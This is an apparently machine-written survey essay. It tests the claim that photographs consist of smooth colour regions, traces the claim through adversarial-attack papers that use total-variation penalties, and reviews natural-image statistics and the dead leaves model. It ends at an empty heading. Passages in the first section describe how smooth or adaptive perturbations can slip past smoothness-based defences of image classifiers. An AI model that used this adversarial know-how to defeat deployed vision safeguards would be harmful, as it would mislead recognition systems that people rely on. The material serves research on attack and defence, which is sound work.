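# Smooth colour regions in photographs and their use in adversarial attack and defence

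## The claim about smooth colour regions and the terms needed to test it

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. A sky, a wall or a cheek covers many pixels whose colour changes slowly from one to the next, and the abrupt changes lie mostly where one object ends and another begins. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an image so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer about it. People who design these attacks cite the regularity of photographs as a reason to make their patterns smooth, and people who design defences cite it as a reason to suspect patterns that are not smooth, or to smooth them away.

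### The 2016 statement and where it came from

Much of the attack literature traces the idea to one sentence in *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), who printed eyeglass frames that misled face-recognition systems. They wrote that natural images "comprise smooth and consistent patches, where colors change only gradually within patches". They concluded that the pattern on the frames should be smooth too, because a smooth pattern makes it easier for the wearer to deny an attack. They also argued that cameras are unlikely to record extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, so a rough pattern might not survive being photographed. This second reason does not depend on what photographs look like.

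Later papers repeat the statement almost word for word. *DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from person detectors. It says that natural images include "smooth and consistent patches with gradual color changes within each patch", and gives the same two reasons for smoothness in the same order. *SAAM* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), which presents a pattern that corrupts a model's estimate of distance, repeats the whole passage. The two papers share a first author, so they are better counted as one repetition than as two. A separate group had already borrowed the wording in *advPattern* (2019), an attack on systems that recognise the same person across several cameras. There the phrase about gradual change describes how the printed pattern should look, and the sentence does not mention photographs.

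In practice, these papers all add a penalty on roughness, called total variation (TV), to the quantity that the attack minimises. Of the nine attacks on person detectors that Wei, Tang and colleagues compared in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), eight used it. Researchers differ more on what the penalty is for. Wei and colleagues class it as a stealth technique, meaning one that keeps people from noticing the pattern, while Guesmi and colleagues list it among the techniques that keep an attack working under real-world conditions. In *TRAP* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, it serves both purposes. *AdvSerial* (2026) introduces it simply as the standard TV loss. *InfraPatch* (2026) is more careful, using the penalty to control local smoothness but not counting it as evidence that the pattern would work on a physical object.

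Sharif and colleagues gave a single citation for the statement about natural images, to *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), and Guesmi and colleagues cite the same paper. It studies a different problem, which is how much of an image can be recovered from the list of numbers a neural network produces for it. Mahendran and Vedaldi started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network produced the same numbers as it had for the original image. Many images fit equally well, and plenty of them look nothing like a photograph. Searching only among natural images would be ideal, but it requires a mathematical model of the set of natural images, which is hard to write down. They used penalties as a proxy instead, including TV, which they described as "encouraging images to consist of piece-wise constant patches".

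That describes what the penalty does to a reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi did not measure how much neighbouring pixels differ in real photographs. They used 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, only to test how well the reconstruction worked. Their only remark on the statistics of photographs, citing Krishnan and Fergus (2009), is that a different family of penalties matches them better. The wording had also changed by the 2016 paper. A piecewise constant image has flat areas with jumps between them, whereas Sharif and colleagues describe areas in which colour changes gradually.

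The 2015 paper gives some indirect support. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the penalty much weaker, the reconstructions still matched the network's numbers accurately but barely resembled natural images. This suggests that very rough images don't look like photographs, but it doesn't show how smooth photographs are. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) cites Mahendran and Vedaldi more carefully, for the narrower point that TV can partially simulate the similarity of neighbouring pixels, but it gives no source for the similarity itself.

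The 2016 statement may still be true, but the evidence has to come from the study of image statistics, in which researchers measure the pixels in a collection of photographs. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) discusses such work, including a set of 256-by-256-pixel images for which the investigators recorded the logarithm of the light intensity at every pixel.

### Images as numbers

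A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The red values together form the red channel, and the green and blue channels are defined the same way. Each number usually has 8 bits, which allows 256 values, from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1, and then write a change of eight steps as 8/255. The face-recognition networks that Sharif and colleagues attacked take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each image has 50,176 pixels and about 150,000 numbers.

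A "natural image" is a photograph of a real scene, whether or not it shows nature. *Recomposed realities* (2025) adopts a definition that covers any photograph of any scene taken with a regular camera, and explicitly includes buildings, streets and vehicles. Such photographs are a tiny fraction of the images a pixel grid can hold. Choosing every pixel value at random almost always produces meaningless noise.

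Smoothness can also be described in terms of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance. A slow fade from bright to dark has a low spatial frequency, and fine stripes have a high one. A row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles, with bright and dark pixels alternating. Any image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies, and its power spectrum records how much each frequency contributes to the image's variance. A smooth image has most of its variance at low frequencies. Mahendran and Vedaldi call adversarial noise "high-pass", meaning that it has high spatial frequencies.

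An area of a photograph in which colour changes little or gradually is better called a "colour region" than a "patch", because "patch" also names a kind of attack in this literature.

### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a model answer wrongly. If $x$ is the image and $r$ the perturbation, the model receives $x + r$. In an ordinary digital attack, the attacker can set every pixel of $r$ within a perturbation budget, which usually caps the size of $r$ at some number $\varepsilon$ to keep the change hard to see. For example, a per-pixel budget of 8/255 lets each channel value move up or down by at most eight steps out of 255. Because this cap applies to each pixel separately, it does not restrict how neighbouring pixels of $r$ relate to each other.

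Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore calculate, for every pixel at once, which direction of change would push the model towards the wrong answer. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recalculates, and repeats this for perhaps a few hundred rounds. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's answers, which is slower but often feasible. In a purely digital test, Sharif and colleagues got Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, to mistake one person for another in all four pairings they tried. The average number of queries for each pairing ranged from 25 to 134. A grey-box attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

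An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one area of an image or object. Wei and colleagues credit the idea to Brown and colleagues, who in 2017 replaced part of an image with a pattern that made a classifier ignore the rest of the scene. An attacker can change each pixel within the patch by any amount, but the patch's position and size are limited, as are its colours if it has to be printed, because a printer can produce only certain colours. The eyeglass frames are a patch in this sense and cover about 6.5% of the face image.

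A faint change spread over the whole image is quite different from a strong change in a small area, so evidence that one is rough does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Total variation

Total variation adds up the local colour change over the whole grid. Its use on images is much older than adversarial attacks; *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), which applies it in a defence, credits TV minimisation to Rudin and colleagues (1992). For one channel of a perturbation $r$, with $r_{i,j}$ the value in row $i$ and column $j$, Sharif and colleagues use

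$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}.$$

The total variation of a pattern $r$, written $TV(r)$, is the sum over all pixels of $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are a pixel's differences from the pixel below and the pixel to the right. To make a smooth pattern, the attacker minimises the model's distance from the desired wrong answer plus a constant times $TV(r)$. A larger constant makes the pattern smoother but may weaken the attack.

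Two perturbations can both use the full per-pixel budget at every pixel and still have very different TV. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and $r$ covers one channel of a 224-by-224 image. If $r$ is a checkerboard, with alternate pixels at plus 8/255 and minus 8/255, every pixel differs from the one below and the one to the right by 16/255, or about 0.063. Each pixel therefore contributes $\sqrt{2} \times 16/255$, or about 0.089, and the 50,176 pixels add up to a TV of roughly 4,450, if we ignore the slightly different sums at the borders. If $r$ is instead a uniform shift, with every pixel at plus 8/255, all the differences are zero and so is the TV.

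If the left half of the channel is at minus 8/255 and the right half is at plus 8/255, only the 224 pixels along the dividing line contribute, by 16/255 each, and the TV is about 14. An even ramp from left to right between the same two values also has a TV of about 14, since each row climbs by the same total amount. So TV, in this form, does not distinguish a sharp edge from a gradual change of the same height. It is higher when values go up and down repeatedly. A low TV is compatible with both the flat areas of the 2015 description and the gradual drift of the 2016 one.

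Sharif and colleagues penalise the TV of the pattern, $r$, but a defender has only the finished image, $x + r$. It follows from the formula that the TV of $x + r$ can differ from the TV of $x$ by at most $TV(r)$. If $r$ is a uniform shift and no pixel reaches the limit of its range, the image has the same TV before and after, so a defender who looks only at TV cannot detect the change. With a patch, the border matters too. The penalty in *InfraPatch* covers only pairs of pixels that both lie inside the patch, so a patch that scores as smooth may still have a sharp edge where it meets the background.

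### What has to be true for a defence to work

The 2016 statement is about photographs. A defence built on it depends on two further claims, and each of the three claims requires a different kind of evidence.

The claim that photographs are smooth can be tested by measuring the neighbour difference, the difference in value between two adjacent pixels. The test requires the whole distribution of these differences over many photographs, because an average would hide both the rare but large differences at edges and the variety among scenes. Gravel or foliage may well be rougher than an attack pattern, in which case a defender can't tell them apart by roughness alone.

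Mahendran and Vedaldi asserted in passing that attacks produce perturbations that are not smooth, describing the noise in earlier attacks as very unlikely to occur in natural images, again without a measurement. There is some reason to expect this, since neither a per-pixel budget nor the aim of causing a wrong answer requires neighbouring pixels to change in similar ways. But that only permits roughness, and whether a perturbation is rough depends on the model and the method of attack. Defenders have still relied on the claim. The defence in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (2023) cuts each colour channel into blocks, computes the TV of every block, and treats blocks with unusually high values as the probable location of a patch. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* uses purification, which means processing the input to remove a possible perturbation before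 it reaches the model. Its method rebuilds the image from a selection of its pixels while keeping the TV low.

Both of those claims could be true and the defence could still fail, because the attacker may be able to make the perturbation smooth. Sharif and colleagues added a TV penalty to their attack in 2016 so that cameras would capture the perturbation and bystanders would be less likely to notice it, but the same penalty would also help an attack get past this defence. *SmoothFool* (Dabouei, 2020) set out to build smooth perturbations and reported that slightly changing their local statistics was enough to make leading defences fail. Other attacks change an image's colours by rule. The one in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applies the same function to every pixel, so that, for example, all the red pixels become light red. Such a perturbation is perfectly flat wherever the photograph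 has a single colour.

Experiments are needed to find out how much requiring smoothness weakens an attack, and the result depends on the type of attack tested. A fixed attack is made without regard to the defence. If fixed attacks happen to produce rough patterns, a smoothness check will catch them, and the defence will look good. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets both the model and the defence, so the attacker can trade some strength for smoothness and search for a pattern that passes the check and still misleads the model. Only tests with adaptive attacks can show whether the attacker can find such a pattern.

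## Measurements of neighbouring pixels in photographs

Huang and Mumford (1999), in *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, measured differences between neighbouring pixels in about 4,000 photographs of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels, supplied by J. H. van Hateren. The photographs are calibrated, so each pixel value is proportional to the light that reached the camera from that point in the scene, but the constant of proportionality is unknown and varies between photographs. Huang and Mumford therefore took the natural logarithm of every value, so that the constant cancels when one pixel is subtracted from another in the same photograph. A difference of 0.1 in log intensity means that one pixel received about 10% more light than the other.

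### How much neighbours differ

Measured from the average of its photograph, the log intensity of a pixel had a standard deviation of 0.79, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 in light. The difference between two horizontal neighbours had a standard deviation of only 0.260, or roughly 25% more or less light. These two figures are enough to work out how strongly neighbours are correlated. If two pixels have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so

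$$\rho = 1 - \frac{0.260^2}{2 \times 0.79^2} \approx 0.95.$$

Huang and Mumford also calculated that neighbouring pixels share 1.80 bits of mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one pixel reduces uncertainty about the other. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.95 would share about 1.6 bits, so the correlation captures most of the dependence.

The shape of the distribution of differences between neighbouring pixels is more informative than their correlation about whether photographs consist of smooth areas with jumps between them. Neighbours that all differed by a similar, modest amount could be just as highly correlated. Kurtosis, one measure of shape, is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails. Huang and Mumford found a kurtosis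 of 17.43 for the neighbour differences, against 4.56 for single pixels. They warned that a few extreme values can greatly change this number and that it "cannot be taken very seriously".

The curve they fitted to the whole distribution depends less on those extremes. It is a generalised Laplace distribution,

$$f(x) \propto e^{-|x/s|^{\alpha}},$$

where $s$ sets the width and $\alpha$ sets the shape. A Gaussian has $\alpha = 2$, and a smaller $\alpha$ gives a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. The best fit was $\alpha = 0.55$, a shape that later researchers built into penalties on roughness. The table compares this curve with a Gaussian of the same standard deviation.

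| Difference between neighbours | Difference in light | Fitted curve | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a quarter of a standard deviation | Under about 7% | 46% of pairs | 20% |
| Over one standard deviation | Over about 30% | 17% | 32% |
| Over four standard deviations | Over a factor of 2.8 | just over 0.9% | 0.006% |

Photographs are mostly smooth. Nearly half of all pairs of neighbouring pixels are almost equal in brightness. Compared with a Gaussian distribution, moderate differences are rarer and very large differences are about 150 times as common.

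*On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) used the van Hateren photographs again, but measured how steeply brightness changes overall at each pixel instead of the horizontal difference. It too found more large differences than Gaussian pixels would produce. Because the photographs were the same, this confirms the earlier calculation but does not show that other photographs behave the same way.

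*Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) analyses data that include more ordinary photographs. Of these, 4,050 come from COCO and 7,072 from Segment Anything, two collections used to train vision models. The paper measures differences between adjacent pixels and between adjacent blocks of pixels, separately for the red, green and blue channels. Most of the best-fitting curves had a peak at zero so sharp that it formed a corner or a spike, and a Gaussian fitted much worse. The curves fitted indoor and outdoor photographs about equally well.

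The tails varied more. In one comparison, which used fairly coarse blocks from the red channel of indoor photographs, the peak was extremely sharp but the tails were light. The investigators also judged the fits by a statistic that is more sensitive to the peak than to the tails. Their results are therefore better evidence that modern photographs contain many tiny differences than that they contain many huge ones.

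None of these distributions shows where in the image the large differences are. They could follow the outlines of objects, as the 2016 statement implies, or be specks scattered over the picture.

### The balance of coarse and fine patterns

The power spectrum describes the image as a whole. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, photographed a wood in New Jersey in springtime, taking 45 images with a wide lens and 25 with a longer one. Averaged over all directions, the power at spatial frequency $k$ followed

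$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = 0.19,$$

where $A$ is a constant. The exponent is thus 1.81, and doubling the frequency divides the power by about 3.5. The rule held over nearly two and a half orders of magnitude in frequency. Researchers often round it to one over frequency squared, in which case each doubling divides the power by four.

When the exponent is exactly 2, every doubling of frequency contributes the same total variance. A wave in an image has a direction as well as a frequency, so the number of different waves between $k$ and $2k$ grows in proportion to $k^2$, which cancels the $1/k^2$ fall in the power of each wave. An image 224 pixels wide covers nearly seven doublings, from 1 cycle to 112, so the finest one contains about a seventh of the variance, compared with about three quarters in random noise, where each pixel is independent of the others.

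Modern collections give similar exponents. *Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (2023) reports 2.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and 2.05 for ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports 2.46 for ImageNet. The two studies fitted their spectra separately, so it isn't clear how much of the gap for ImageNet comes from shrinking the photographs.

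The exponent also varies from scene to scene. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a range for natural scenes that corresponds to exponents between 1.6 and 3.0, with a peak at about 2.4. Each doubling of frequency divides the power by eight at an exponent of 3.0, and by about three at 1.6. A defender who rejected every image that departed from the average spectrum would therefore reject some genuine photographs.

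The spectrum is also weak evidence for colour regions. A Gaussian random image can have any spectrum, so the spectrum alone cannot show whether a distribution is Gaussian. Ruderman had pointed this out, but *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* treats the value $\eta = 0.19$ as a sign of structure that a Gaussian distribution lacks. Yoonessi, Kingdom and Alqawlaq (2008), in *Is color patchy?*, describe how shifting the waves that make up a photograph by random amounts removes every uniform region but leaves the spectrum exactly the same.

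*Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) divided a single photograph into fifteen squares of 512 by 512 pixels with quite different content and found that the exponent was close to 2 in all of them.

### Shrinking a photograph to a classifier's input size

Image classifiers often take inputs of a few hundred pixels on each side, much smaller than the photographs in van Hateren's collection. Shrinking a photograph may make it rougher, since neighbouring pixels then represent points that were further apart in the original. A photograph with a shorter side of 1,024 pixels must shrink by a factor of about 4.6 to reduce that side to 224 pixels. If its brightness changed at a steady rate, neighbours in the small version would differ about 4.6 times as much as before.

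Ruderman replaced square blocks of pixels in photographs with their averages, using blocks of up to 32 by 32 pixels, and compared the resulting distributions. After he rescaled them to the same width, the distributions of log intensity had the same shape at every block size. So did the distributions of local steepness, over nearly four orders of magnitude in probability. A plausible reason for this property, called scale invariance, is that objects can appear at any distance from the camera and therefore at any size. At each block size, the photographs had more uniform areas and more steep changes than a Gaussian image.

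The distributions narrowed slowly as the blocks grew. Their standard deviation fell in proportion to $N^{-0.2}$, where $N$ is the side of the block, and the other local quantities that Ruderman tested followed the same rule. Shrinking a photograph by a factor of 4.6 should therefore leave about 74% of its contrast, compared with about 22% if the pixels were independent noise. The differences between neighbouring pixels should also fall to about 74% of their original size, so the correlation between neighbours should stay roughly the same, as should the mixture of flat areas and sharp jumps.

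Huang and Mumford found that scale invariance holds almost exactly over short distances, but that photographs deviate from it systematically over long ones. Differences between pixels grew faster with vertical than with horizontal distance, which they attributed mainly to photographs with sky at the top and ground at the bottom. Ruderman's result applies to photographs shrunk by averaging each block of pixels. Some programs instead keep one pixel from each block and discard the others, which leaves larger differences between neighbours because the detail within a block isn't averaged out.

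If neighbour differences are roughly the same at a classifier's input size, they can be compared with a typical perturbation budget. Ordinary image files store approximately the light raised to the power 1/2.2. For a mid-grey pixel with a value of 128, a neighbour difference of one standard deviation is therefore about 16 steps out of 255, and a quarter of a standard deviation is about 4 steps. These figures ignore other camera processing and the contrast lost in shrinking the image. A checkerboard perturbation with a budget of 8/255 adds a difference of 16 steps between every pair of neighbours. That is large compared with the differences in the smoother half of the photograph, but about one pair in six already differs by at least that much. Based only on the size of neighbour differences, such a perturbation should be easy for a defender to see in a clear sky and hard to see in a hedge.

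### Colour

The figures so far are mostly for brightness, whereas the 2016 statement is about colour. Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998), in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*, photographed 12 scenes dominated by foliage, in Maryland and in Queensland, with a camera that recorded 43 narrow bands of wavelength at each pixel. From these bands they calculated how strongly each point would stimulate the three types of cone in the human retina, which respond mainly to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. They took logarithms and looked for three combinations of the cone signals that were uncorrelated with one another. The results were very close to simple whole-number mixtures:

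| Axis | Mixture of log cone signals | Standard deviation (base-10 log units) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $(L + M + S)/\sqrt{3}$ | 0.353 |
| Yellow–blue | $(L + M - 2S)/\sqrt{6}$ | 0.0732 |
| Red–green | $(L - M)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.00745 |

Brightness accounts for about 96% of the total variance, while the red–green signal fluctuates by only about 1.7%.

The proportions depend on how one measures colour. *Little information loss with red-green color deficient vision in natural environments* uses a colour scale designed to match human perception. Over 50 scenes, lightness accounted for 77% of the variance, yellow–blue for 15% and red–green for 8%. Brightness has the largest share on either scale. A change in brightness moves the red, green and blue values of an image file together, so differences between neighbouring pixels in each channel will mostly reflect brightness too.

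Ruderman and colleagues then repeated the analysis on blocks of three by three pixels, which have 27 cone signals each. The method allowed patterns that mixed the three axes, but almost every pattern they found lay along only one. On each axis, finer patterns had less variance than coarser ones, so colour is smooth over a few pixels in much the same sense as brightness. Variance fell more steeply for brightness, which they suspected was an effect of the camera's optics.

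The three signals are uncorrelated but not independent. At the border of an object all three tend to change sharply, although the direction of one change does not predict that of the others. Fine, MacLeod and Boynton (2003), in *Surface segmentation based on the luminance and color statistics of natural scenes*, used this pattern to judge whether two pixels belong to the same surface. They sampled 24,000 pairs of pixels from the same 12 scenes at each of several distances. The distributions of differences were sharply peaked for pixels close together and became less peaked as the distance grew.

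Their explanation was that any set of pairs is a mixture of pairs on one surface and pairs on two. They had no labels for the surfaces. As a starting point they took adjacent pixels as examples of a single surface, and pixels from different photographs as examples of different surfaces. The mixture that fitted best implied that the probability of sharing a surface falls exponentially with distance, from about 86% for adjacent pixels to about 40% for pixels six apart. Bayes' rule then gives the probability for a particular pair:

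$$P(\text{same} \mid d, r) = \frac{P(\text{same} \mid r)\; p(d \mid \text{same})}{p(d \mid r)},$$

where $r$ is the distance between the pixels and $d$ stands for their differences in brightness and in the two colour signals.

To check these estimates, Fine and colleagues had two people, one of them a co-author, look at small excerpts from the scenes and rate how likely each pixel was to share a surface with the central one. The model's estimates correlated with the two people's ratings at 0.42 and 0.51, and the ratings correlated with each other at 0.50. When the model used brightness alone, its correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.38. The model did slightly better (0.54 and 0.66) on photographs of man-made settings that had not been used to build it, but the two people also agreed more closely on those photographs (0.75).

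This supports the idea that pixels have similar colours within a surface and differ more between surfaces. But the investigators excluded any excerpt that an observer considered impossible to divide into surfaces, including those with heavy texture throughout, so the test omitted some of the cases where the idea is most likely to fail.

Yoonessi and colleagues measured uniform regions more directly, in 758 photographs of natural and urban scenes. They separated each photograph into brightness, yellow–blue and red–green layers, filtered each layer at four scales, and counted the share of pixels where the filtered signal stayed close to its average. The red–green layers had the most uniform area, followed by yellow–blue and then brightness. The researchers had predicted this order because shadows and shading change a surface's brightness much more than its colour. The slope of the spectrum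 was only weakly related to the amount of uniform area, with correlations no stronger than −0.48. This measurement comes closest to testing the 2016 statement, and it supports the statement better for colour considered separately from brightness than for brightness itself. A smoothness check on the red, green and blue channels would still detect changes caused by shading.

Penacchio, Haigh and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Discomfort and Variations in Chromaticity in Art and Nature*, measured how far apart adjacent pixels lie on a standard colour chart that leaves out brightness. Large differences were not typical of the 832 photographs of nature they examined, although infrequent arrangements such as colourful fruit against leaves can produce them. Some of the abstract artworks they tested had higher average differences than typical natural scenes, so a genuine image can lie outside the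 normal range for photographs of nature.

The most recent colour study, *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (Belsten, Frady and Olshausen, 2026), used 503 images with more than 225 million pixels. Belsten and colleagues found almost the same three axes as Ruderman and colleagues, though their data include the 12 scenes from that earlier study. Strongly coloured pixels were rare but much more common than in a Gaussian distribution, with a kurtosis of 30 on the red–green axis. Belsten and colleagues analysed pixels individually, without comparing neighbours. They also left out one large collection because its statistics were substantially different, so the three axes may differ between sets of photographs.

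### Differences between scenes and cameras

The neighbour correlation of 0.95 is an average over one collection. In the New Jersey woods, Ruderman found that predicting a pixel from its vertical neighbour left an error of nearly 70% of the pixels' standard deviation. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, whereas a correlation of 0.95 would give an error of about 32%. Even predicting from all eight surrounding pixels left an error of about 50% in the woods. The two studies used different cameras, pixel sizes and directions, so foliage may not explain the whole difference in correlation, but the difference shows how much a smoothness threshold could depend on the photographs used to set it. The spectrum also varied between settings, with an exponent of about 2.3 for Ruderman's photographs of a beach and 1.81 for the woods.

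Several of the collections also cover a deliberately narrow range of scenes. Belsten and colleagues removed every image that contained man-made objects, because people may have chosen their colours to suit human vision. Penacchio and colleagues made a similar selection from one of their two sources. Collections of woods and foliage contain little text or patterned fabric, where sharp transitions can fill most of the area. A defender would have to measure images of text and patterned fabric separately, since a page of print or a checked shirt could fail a roughness test without any attack.

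The camera also affects the measurements. Lens blur removes fine detail and makes neighbouring pixels more alike, whereas sensor noise makes them differ. Yoonessi and colleagues simulated the effect of noise on images of two uniform halves separated by an edge. Without noise, the filtered images had a kurtosis of about 40. Noise at 10% of the signal strength reduced the average to between 4.5 and 6, depending on the layer. Kurtosis measured with different cameras may therefore differ even when the scenes are equally smooth.

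Most consumer cameras record only one colour at each point on the sensor and fill in the other two from neighbouring points, which creates some similarity between neighbouring pixels regardless of the scene. The cameras then reduce noise, sharpen edges and compress the file. Huang and Mumford's calibrated photographs were meant to record the light in the scene, but a defender receives the processed file. To set a threshold, the defender would need measurements of the differences between neighbouring pixels in files with similar processing, at the image size the classifier uses.

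## Physical and mathematical explanations of the measurements

Photographs are smooth partly because of the objects photographed and partly because of what the camera does to the light. A painted wall or a pear consists mostly of one material, which reflects about the same proportion of each colour of light everywhere. The light falling on it usually varies gradually, because it depends on the surface's angle and its distance from the lamp or window. On a matte ball 200 pixels wide and lit from one side, brightness rises linearly from zero to its maximum across the lit half, so each pixel is brighter than the last by only 1% of the maximum. At the ball's outline, the next pixel may show a wall several metres behind it, whose colour is unrelated to the ball's.

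Colour can also change abruptly within a single object, for example at the edge of a sharp shadow or in print, fabric and bark. Researchers have generated artificial images that contain little besides overlapping objects to find out how much overlap alone can explain.

### The dead leaves model

The best-known images of this kind come from the dead leaves model, whose name refers to leaves on the ground that partly cover one another. The mathematician Matheron described it in 1968 in work on porous materials. Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, adapted it to photographs. Their basic version builds an image as follows:

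1. Choose a random point, inside the frame or somewhat outside it, as the centre of a disc.
2. Draw the disc's radius at random from a fixed distribution of sizes.
3. Give the whole disc one brightness, drawn at random and independent of every other disc.
4. Place the disc behind all the earlier ones, so that it shows only through the gaps, and repeat until no gaps remain.

Placing leaves from front to back gives the same statistics as dropping new ones on top indefinitely, and the program can stop once the frame is full.

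The discs have to be opaque. *On Advances in Statistical Modeling of Natural Images* (Srivastava, Lee and colleagues, 2003) also reviews models that add the brightnesses of overlapping objects, as if they were transparent. Lee and colleagues point out that scale-invariant models of this type do not produce the sharp peak at zero in the distribution of neighbour differences.

### Why small objects must outnumber large ones

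The distribution of sizes follows from scale invariance, the finding that photographs have nearly the same statistics after shrinking. Let $f(r)$ be the distribution of radii and $\lambda$ the density of discs. The expected number of discs with a centre in a small area $dx\,dy$, a depth within $dz$ and a radius within $dr$ is

$$\lambda f(r)\,dx\,dy\,dz\,dr.$$

Now rescale the image by a factor $\sigma$, which replaces $x$, $y$ and $r$ with $\sigma x$, $\sigma y$ and $\sigma r$ but leaves depth alone. The expected number becomes

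$$\lambda \sigma^3 f(\sigma r)\,dx\,dy\,dz\,dr,$$

with one factor of $\sigma$ for each of the three rescaled quantities. If the statistics are to stay the same, the two expressions must be equal for every $\sigma$, so $f(r) = \sigma^3 f(\sigma r)$. The only solution is $f(r) \propto 1/r^3$, which Lee and colleagues call the cubic law of sizes.

Chen (2005), in *On the Statistics of Natural Images*, gives a more visual derivation. If an image is shrunk to half its width and height, four copies fill the original frame. Discs that had radii of 10 to 20 pixels now have radii of 5 to 10, and there are four times as many of them. For the result to be statistically indistinguishable from the original, the original must have contained four times as many discs with radii of 5 to 10 pixels as with radii of 10 to 20. Each smaller disc has a quarter of the area, so the discs in each doubling of radius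 have the same total area before overlap.

This is also why the model needs a smallest and a largest size. Without a lower limit, there would be infinitely many doublings below any given size, and microscopic discs would cover the whole image. Lee and colleagues prove that without an upper limit, a single disc would almost certainly fill the frame. Any real choice of limits makes the scale invariance only approximate.

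Chen checked the law on nine of the van Hateren photographs by joining neighbouring pixels into one region whenever their log brightness differed by less than a small threshold. The cubic law implies that the number of regions of area $A$ falls as $1/A^2$. The fitted exponents ranged from about 1.9 to 2.6, depending on the photograph, the threshold and the range of areas used. These regions are close to colour regions as defined here, though they are not necessarily objects. They come in a very wide range of sizes.

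The derivation shows which sizes scale invariance requires, but not why those sizes occur in the world. One possible explanation is perspective, which makes distant objects look smaller. Chen calculated that objects standing near flat ground would produce roughly the right mixture of apparent sizes, and laser measurements of distance in 25 forest scenes fitted this fairly well. Perspective may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the statistics also stayed nearly the same when Chen shrank many close-up images of textures and horizontal strips of a photograph that each showed things at about the same distance.

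### Pairs on one object and pairs on two

In the model, two points on the same disc have exactly the same brightness, and two points on different discs have independent brightnesses. Let $P_{\text{same}}(x)$ be the probability that two points a distance $x$ apart lie on the same disc. The difference $d$ between them then has the distribution

$$p(d) = P_{\text{same}}(x)\,\delta(d) + \left[1 - P_{\text{same}}(x)\right] q(d),$$

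where $\delta(d)$ is a spike at zero and $q(d)$ is the distribution of the difference between two independently chosen brightnesses. The spike comes from pairs on one object, and the long tails come from pairs that straddle a boundary.

In this model, the correlation between the brightness values at two points equals $P_{\text{same}}(x)$, the probability that both points lie on the same disc. If brightness is measured relative to its average, the expected product of the two values is the variance when the points lie on the same disc and zero when they lie on different discs. The covariance is therefore the variance times $P_{\text{same}}(x)$, and dividing by the variance gives the correlation. The correlation of 0.95 calculated from Huang and Mumford's measurements would then mean that about one neighbouring pair in twenty straddles a boundary.

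Real photographs can't be that simple. If only 5% of pairs straddled a boundary and the rest were identical, at most 5% could differ. But in the curve that Huang and Mumford fitted, 17% of pairs differ by more than one standard deviation. Blur and texture both contribute to the discrepancy, and they bias the estimate in opposite directions.

Blur reduces the effect of boundaries on the correlation. If it splits each jump of height $h$ into two steps of $h/2$, the squared differences at the boundary add up to $h^2/2$ instead of $h^2$, so each boundary lowers the correlation by half as much. A correlation of 0.95 would then imply about one boundary for every ten pairs, if we ignore the effect of blur on the variance of single pixels.

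Averaging the light within each pixel has a similar effect. In the version of the model that Lee and colleagues simulated, disc radii ranged from an eighth of a pixel to 2,048 pixels, and their formula for $P_{\text{same}}$ gives only about 0.58 for two points one pixel apart. Averaging merges clusters of tiny discs into what looks like the texture of a larger object, so a larger share of pairs appears to lie on one object.

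Texture lowers the correlation without adding any boundaries. If it adds independent variation to each pixel, making up a fraction $t$ of the total variance, the correlation between neighbours becomes $(1-t)P_{\text{same}}$. A correlation of 0.95 would then mean that about one pair in 33 straddles a boundary if $t = 0.02$, but that no pairs do if $t = 0.05$, because texture would explain the entire shortfall from 1. The correlation alone is therefore not enough to determine how many boundaries a photograph contains.

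Fine and colleagues estimated that 86% of adjacent pixel pairs share a surface, which implies that about one pair in seven is separated by a boundary. They assumed that differences within a surface do not grow with distance. But when Lee and colleagues fitted a similar mixture to the van Hateren photographs, pairs assigned to one "object" differed more the further apart they were. They interpret this to mean that objects have parts, as a forest has trees and a tree has leaves, so the number of boundaries depends on what one counts as an object.

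### How closely the model matches photographs

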